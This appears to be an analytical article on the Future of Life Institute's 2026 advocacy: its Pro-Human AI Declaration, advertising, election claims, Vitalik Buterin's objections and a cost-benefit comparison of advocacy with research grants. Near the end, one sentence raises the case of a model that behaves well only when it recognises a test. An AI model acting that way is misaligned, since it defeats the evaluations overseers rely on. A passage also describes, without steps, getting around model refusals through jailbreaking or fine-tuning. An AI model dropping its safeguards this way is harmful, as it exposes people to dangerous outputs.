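FLI invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Verge placed the meeting in early January 2026, in an article whose opening appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The resulting text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is dated 26–28 January. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), a web page with the same preamble, carries the same dates, so The Verge was probably a few weeks off.

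FLI released the declaration on 4 March. Its 33 principles, grouped under five headings, include the ban on superintelligence, off-switches, a right to delete personal data, labels for AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophes. They would also require companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts before release, as they would test a drug.

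The Future of Life Institute's list of endorsers includes the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the Congress of Christian Leaders; and Progressive Democrats of America. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. By September more than a million people had signed.

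Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a teachers' union can sign because of chatbots in schools without committing to a fight over superintelligence. FLI risks building a broad coalition that stops campaigning once it wins protections for children. The Seismic Foundation, which endorsed the declaration, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) found that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters favoured human oversight of AI. The two findings are compatible, since people can agree with a principle and still care more about something else.

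The most concrete result came from Florida. Five days after the declaration, FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. FLI can take direct credit for this arrangement, though it is far removed from preventing an AI takeover.

Aguirre has since co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has over 50 member organisations, and FLI has held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

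### Advertising in five states

FLI had begun advertising before the declaration came out. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced "Protect What's Human" on 9 February 2026. FLI "could spend up to $8 million" on the campaign, which would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The $8 million was a ceiling, though press reports often give it as the cost. It was more than FLI had spent on all its marketing in 2025, and about twenty times what it reported for lobbying in 2024.

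Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, put that state's share at $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertising. The two advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children on bicycles, farmers in wheat fields and carpenters at work. The narration describes tools that made people stronger but "never replaced the people who held them". Aguirre told the site he wanted the public to demand government action, and called outside safety tests before companies deploy AI systems a "bare minimum".

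Because the campaign appeals for safety standards in general, most of its advertising probably falls outside the lobbying limit, but its success is also hard to measure. FLI could have tested whether the advertisements changed opinion by running them in randomly chosen counties and comparing opinion there with opinion elsewhere. A statewide shift in support is weak evidence that they worked, since people were hearing about AI from many other sources in 2026.

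### The autumn of 2026

All five states elected a senator that November. As a charity, FLI could not support or oppose candidates, but two days after the vote Michael Kleinman, who runs its US policy work, declared in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026). He argued that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and punished some who took Silicon Valley's money.

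Kleinman named no candidate and gave no numbers. The inference is also flawed, because if candidates of both parties favour some regulation, many of the winners will too, whatever made people vote for them. Before the election, WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, had described a bipartisan consensus that Congress needed to set more rules for AI. A better test would be whether, in close races where the candidates clearly disagreed about AI, those who favoured regulation did better than others in their party.

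FLI would not be mainly responsible for even a good result in such races. Super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, had put $43.3 million into congressional races over AI by the summer. The main spender on the side of regulation was a separate group, Public First Action, which had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). FLI may have helped make AI an issue candidates wanted to talk about, but so did lost jobs, data centres and chatbots.

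Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, joined another campaign on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. They signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* as individuals, with their FLI titles. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, and urged people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the Center for AI Safety had organised the campaign. Tallinn, the FLI director who invested early in Anthropic, is not among the listed signatories.

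Tegmark had praised the same company nine months earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he commended Anthropic and OpenAI for insisting on human control over AI that kills. The two views are consistent, since a company can refuse a dangerous military contract and still build dangerous AI.

The biggest change in the debate that autumn came from the AI laboratories. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. FLI had asked for something similar three and a half years earlier, but the industry faced more immediate pressures from within. In June Anthropic had urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing. In July AI company employees signed a public statement in favour of being able to pace development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir,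 2026), a copy of the list of signatories, lists 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. In September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026).

FLI may have helped indirectly by making a pause a familiar idea that an executive could endorse without sounding eccentric. There is no sign of a more direct link. Of the four men, only Musk signed the 2023 letter.

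## 2026: Buterin's objection and the dispute over advocacy and research grants

On 13 March 2026, nine days after FLI released the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Buterin explained on X where he and FLI disagreed. He wanted to correct the record because people kept linking him to FLI's policies over his gift. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, his position was that a donor doesn't endorse everything a recipient does and gains no right to take part in its decisions. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026) reports that he had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public.

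### What Buterin objected to

In 2021 FLI had shown Buterin a roadmap that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. He wrote that FLI had since gone through "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method. He said FLI's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

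Buterin was right that FLI had moved toward advocacy, but the change was less complete than he implied. FLI still funded research on nuclear war in 2024, and the millions it gave to Tegmark's news project arguably helped people find the truth. FLI had also campaigned with open letters and a viral film long before 2021, so a donor could have expected more advocacy. Buterin could hardly have foreseen its scale, since he expected the tokens to bring in $25 million at most.

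He also worried that putting large sums into coordinated politics could provoke a backlash, or solve problems in a way that was "both authoritarian and fragile" even if nobody intended it. He argued that governments that restrict a dangerous technology tend to exempt their national security agencies, which are often a source of the danger. The EU AI Act has such an exemption for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

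Buterin's main example was biosafety. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes him describing FLI's approach as building safeguards into AI models and DNA synthesis machines so that they refuse to make anything dangerous. Users can get around a model's refusals by jailbreaking it (wording a request so that the model ignores its rules) or fine-tuning it (training it further). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with a suitable computer can do this. Buterin feared that people who relied on safeguards would therefore want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one "good-guy" company dominate the world.

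The technical point is sound for open models but weaker for DNA synthesis. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and its customers can't retrain its software. They could split an order among several suppliers or tamper with a machine in their own laboratory, but the check still makes an attack harder. The political prediction does not fit FLI well either. FLI wants to stop every company from building superintelligence, and in November three of its leaders publicly attacked Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

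Buterin would rather build defences and share them openly. He calls this approach d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* gives the example of his recent funding of about $40 million for secure hardware and defensive tools. Clean indoor air and software without exploitable bugs protect people whether or not an attacker's AI model refuses harmful requests. They would help much less against a superintelligent system that its developer can't control, which is FLI's greatest fear. Buterin and FLI therefore disagree partly about whether the main threat is people who misuse AI or the AI itself.

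He praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he said "unites conservatives, progressives and libertarians, America, Europe and China", and welcomed FLI's research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. His praise for the declaration is in tension with his complaints, because it came out of this kind of cultural campaigning and calls for a ban that only governments could enforce. Buterin seems to object less to politics in general than to politics that gives one government or company power over everyone else.

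### What FLI owed its donor

Aguirre replied that FLI also funds technical work. It does, but the amounts are small. In 2024, the grant for work with Russell's group and the hardware security contract with Mithril Security together made up about a tenth of FLI's spending. Including the fellowships would raise that share somewhat.

FLI had few legal obligations to Buterin. A US charity must spend a gift on its charitable purposes and respect any narrower terms the donor sets. Buterin set none, and a roadmap that a charity shows a donor beforehand is not normally a term of the gift. He could have asked for conditions or given the tokens in stages, but he was rushing to get rid of them before the price collapsed.

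The moral question is harder. A charity that drops a plan that helped persuade someone to give should tell the donor and explain why, and it should not use the donor's name to promote the new plan. FLI appears to have met most of this duty, since it discussed the change with Buterin and says openly that he has no role in its decisions. A duty to follow the roadmap would make less sense, because FLI wrote it before ChatGPT existed and for a donor who expected to give only a few per cent of what FLI received.

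### The case for advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws, has made the most detailed argument for advocacy. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he argued that the central problem is executives' incentives. They keep much of the profit and glory from releasing a model too early, but face few of the consequences if it hurts people. Most victims never sue, and most of those who do lose or settle for small sums. In his view, more papers on the subject won't change this, but a law could, by requiring companies to get a second opinion from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before they deploy a billion-dollar model. He also argued that a law can affect how these companies spend all their money, which is more than any donor can match.

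Green-Lowe counted about 200 full-time researchers and about 56 advocates working on US AI governance in 2025. He compared this to a building site with more surveyors than carpenters. Surveyors are useful because they make carpenters more productive, so their usefulness depends on how many carpenters there are. The comparison leaves out time, since a good paper can still help advocates who start work ten years later. Green-Lowe would answer that there may not be ten years. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his overview of the series, he accepted that a new field needs abstract research but thought AI governance had already done most of it.

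Research can also go unused. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025), an essay by a former CAIP employee (AIS stands for AI safety), repeats Green-Lowe's estimate that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A staffer can't read much governance research in that time, so someone has to turn the research into a bill and explain it in a meeting.

Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the matter, because CAIP was running out of money. He was comparing advocacy only with research on governance, and he told one reader that he had "no complaints at all" about technical research. He expected companies to adopt most good safety methods soon after someone invented them.

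So he did not show that FLI should campaign instead of repeating its 2015 grants. That conclusion also requires that companies will adopt safety methods only while they are cheap, which is plausible. If one company alone adopted a method that delayed each new model by six months, it could lose billions and fall behind its rivals, but a law can impose the delay on those rivals too.

### The case for research grants

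Most funders have preferred research. The former CAIP employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. Open Philanthropy declined to fund CAIP, which closed in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, supported it. The refusals reflected problems at CAIP as well as funders' views on advocacy, as CAIP had hired too quickly and its staff disagreed about strategy.

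Funders worry most that advocacy will backfire. A failed research project usually only wastes money, while a clumsy campaign can lock in a bad law or turn AI safety into one party's cause. A reader of Green-Lowe's post thought this had already happened when the Biden administration took up safety ideas and Republicans turned against them. Green-Lowe believed Republican opposition was weak, and advised advocates to insist on co-sponsors from both parties. FLI's coalition of Bannon, Rice and Sanders supporters is in the spirit of that advice.

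Research can also outlast a government, because no president can revoke a published method for finding dangerous behaviour in a model. By contrast, Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers report safety test results for the most powerful models, lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it. Advocates can also learn from research which policies to ask for. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy saw no consensus even on whether it would be good to speed up AI development, though by 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies.

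Philanthropists can also fund research, and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that they can act before regulators do. The technology site TNW gave the example of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory funded by Coefficient that investigated an incident involving OpenAI in 2026.

Other scientists can check a research result by repeating the experiment, but the effects of advocacy are harder to check. CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got three offices to accept changes to draft bills, yet its former employee admitted that "we don't really know" what it achieved. It is also hard to judge whether a research grant was worthwhile, as Open Philanthropy's review of the Musk grants showed. Research can also do harm. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly for safety, and it then helped OpenAI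 turn a language model into ChatGPT.

### When a campaign beats a grant

Suppose a donor spends $10 million campaigning for a rule that would make AI companies spend $1 billion on safety. If the campaign raises the chance of the rule being adopted by one percentage point, it adds $10 million of expected safety spending, the same amount the donor could have funded directly through research grants.

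That is too generous to the campaign for two reasons. It may provoke a backlash that lowers the chance of the rule, so only the net change counts. Companies will also spend part of the $1 billion on paperwork, or on work they would have done anyway, so a dollar of compliance is probably worth less than a dollar of well-chosen research. The campaign's value, measured in research spending, is therefore:

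(chance gained − chance lost to backlash) × value of a compliance dollar × $1 billion

| Chance gained | Chance lost to backlash | Value of a compliance dollar | Value of the $10 million campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0 | $1.00 | $10 million |
| 3 points | 1 point | $1.00 | $20 million |
| 3 points | 1 point | $0.25 | $5 million |
| 5 points | 1 point | $0.25 | $10 million |
| 1 point | 2 points | $0.25 | −$2.5 million |

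A donor knows the cost of the campaign and can roughly estimate the cost of the rule. The answer also depends on how much good compliance does and on the net change in the rule's chances. Reasonable people could estimate that change at anywhere from below zero to several percentage points. Backlash matters most to someone like Buterin, because it can make a campaign worse than doing nothing. It may also spread to other bills, which the formula ignores. But a rule that made companies spend $1 billion every year for five years would need only a fifth of the net gain in its chances.

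Cheap advocacy has to achieve much less to justify its cost. If a dollar spent on compliance is worth 25 cents, all of FLI's lobbying spending for 2024 would pay for itself by raising the chance of such a rule by 0.16 percentage points. An $8 million advertising campaign would have to raise it by 3.2 points. FLI's comments on the EU AI Act are therefore easier to defend than its television advertisements, even if both helped.

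### Who has more money

Advocates often say they need large budgets because their opponents have larger ones. The figures below cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a sense of scale.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| FLI's lobbying, 2024 | $0.4 million |
| Federal lobbying by eight large technology companies, first half of 2025 | $36 million |
| FLI's total spending, 2025 | $46.2 million |
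| Public First Action, raised by the end of June 2026 | more than $80 million |
| Leading the Future, funds at its launch in 2025 | more than $100 million |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | about $13 billion |

The lobbying total, from the watchdog group Issue One, also covers lobbying on subjects other than AI, but the companies spent about ninety times as much on lobbying in six months as FLI did in a year. FLI's whole budget for 2025 was less than two days of OpenAI's revenue.

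In elections, by contrast, Hashim and Irwin (2026) thought safety groups had become a major funding force. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, has received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It reported no new donations for the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to their article, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

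Some of that safety money also comes from the AI industry. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, and Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that Amodei gave $1 million to the associated super PAC. FLI refuses donations from Anthropic and has funded most of its work with proceeds from a memecoin. This makes it more independent than most safety organisations, because it can criticise any AI company without risking its income.

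Some critics think AI safety groups already have too much money. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who traces the funding of groups concerned with AI risk. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt raised her estimate to nearly $3 billion. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* gives $1.25 billion for six grantmakers linked to effective altruism in 2025 alone.

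These totals are poor measures of political spending. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, but Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as also a major force in global health and animal welfare. Weiss-Blatt's estimates concern AI risk, but they combine research with campaigning and cover many years. If her latest estimate counts Buterin's gift at book value, the gift makes up more than a fifth of the total. If 3% of $3 billion went to advocacy, it received $90 million, though its share has probably risen since the 2026 elections began. Sacks has a point that a few rich donors pay for much of the field, but this doesn't show that they created the public's distrust.

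### Why the return is so hard to measure

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explained the difficulty in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They compared two American campaigns that had each lasted more than a decade, with plenty of money and business allies. One helped pass health care reform in 2010. The other sought a limit on carbon emissions with tradable permits, and its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mostly luck, in which case a funder who judged the two campaigns by their results would learn the wrong lesson.

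An advocacy group's effect is hard to measure because many groups work on any successful law, most campaigns fail, and nobody can rerun the year without that group. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may not work again. To detect the effect of a campaign that raised a bill's chances from 10% to 11%, a researcher would need about 15,000 bills with such a campaign and another 15,000 without.

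Economists have had more success estimating the returns on corporate lobbying, because companies' gains come in dollars. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz found in 2009 that firms which lobbied for one American tax break gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent. But they picked a campaign that succeeded, so their figure is a poor guide to the average return. Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy policy in Congress included failures. Kang estimated that lobbying barely changed a policy's chance of passing, yet earned an average return of over 130% because so much money was at stake. The invented example follows the same logic, except that FLI, unlike an energy company, has to guess what a win is worth.

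Teles and Schmitt advised funders to stop judging campaigns one at a time. They recommended that funders support many different efforts, evaluate them together over a long period, and back organisations that understand politics and adapt well. The same journal later published *Assessing Advocacy*, a more structured method for rating a proposal on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions.

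FLI does well on adaptability because it has moved from scientists' letters to a coalition with unions and churches. But this kind of evaluation needs an independent judge, and FLI shares most of its board with its main funder. It also takes time. Teles and Schmitt were thinking of causes that can wait decades for an opening, and FLI believes AI policy can't wait that long.

### Rules need tests

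Advocacy and research also depend on each other. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behaviour, but legislators can't invent the tests. If researchers have no reliable way to detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, a company can obey the law and still release a dangerous model. Researchers need the law too, because a company may ignore a good test if it is expensive and rivals don't have to use it.

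FLI's own proposals depend on research in the same way. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for off-switches, which Armstrong and Orseau studied with help from a Musk grant. The Statement on Superintelligence makes scientific consensus one condition for ending its ban. Campaigning can't produce that consensus, so someone has to pay for the research.
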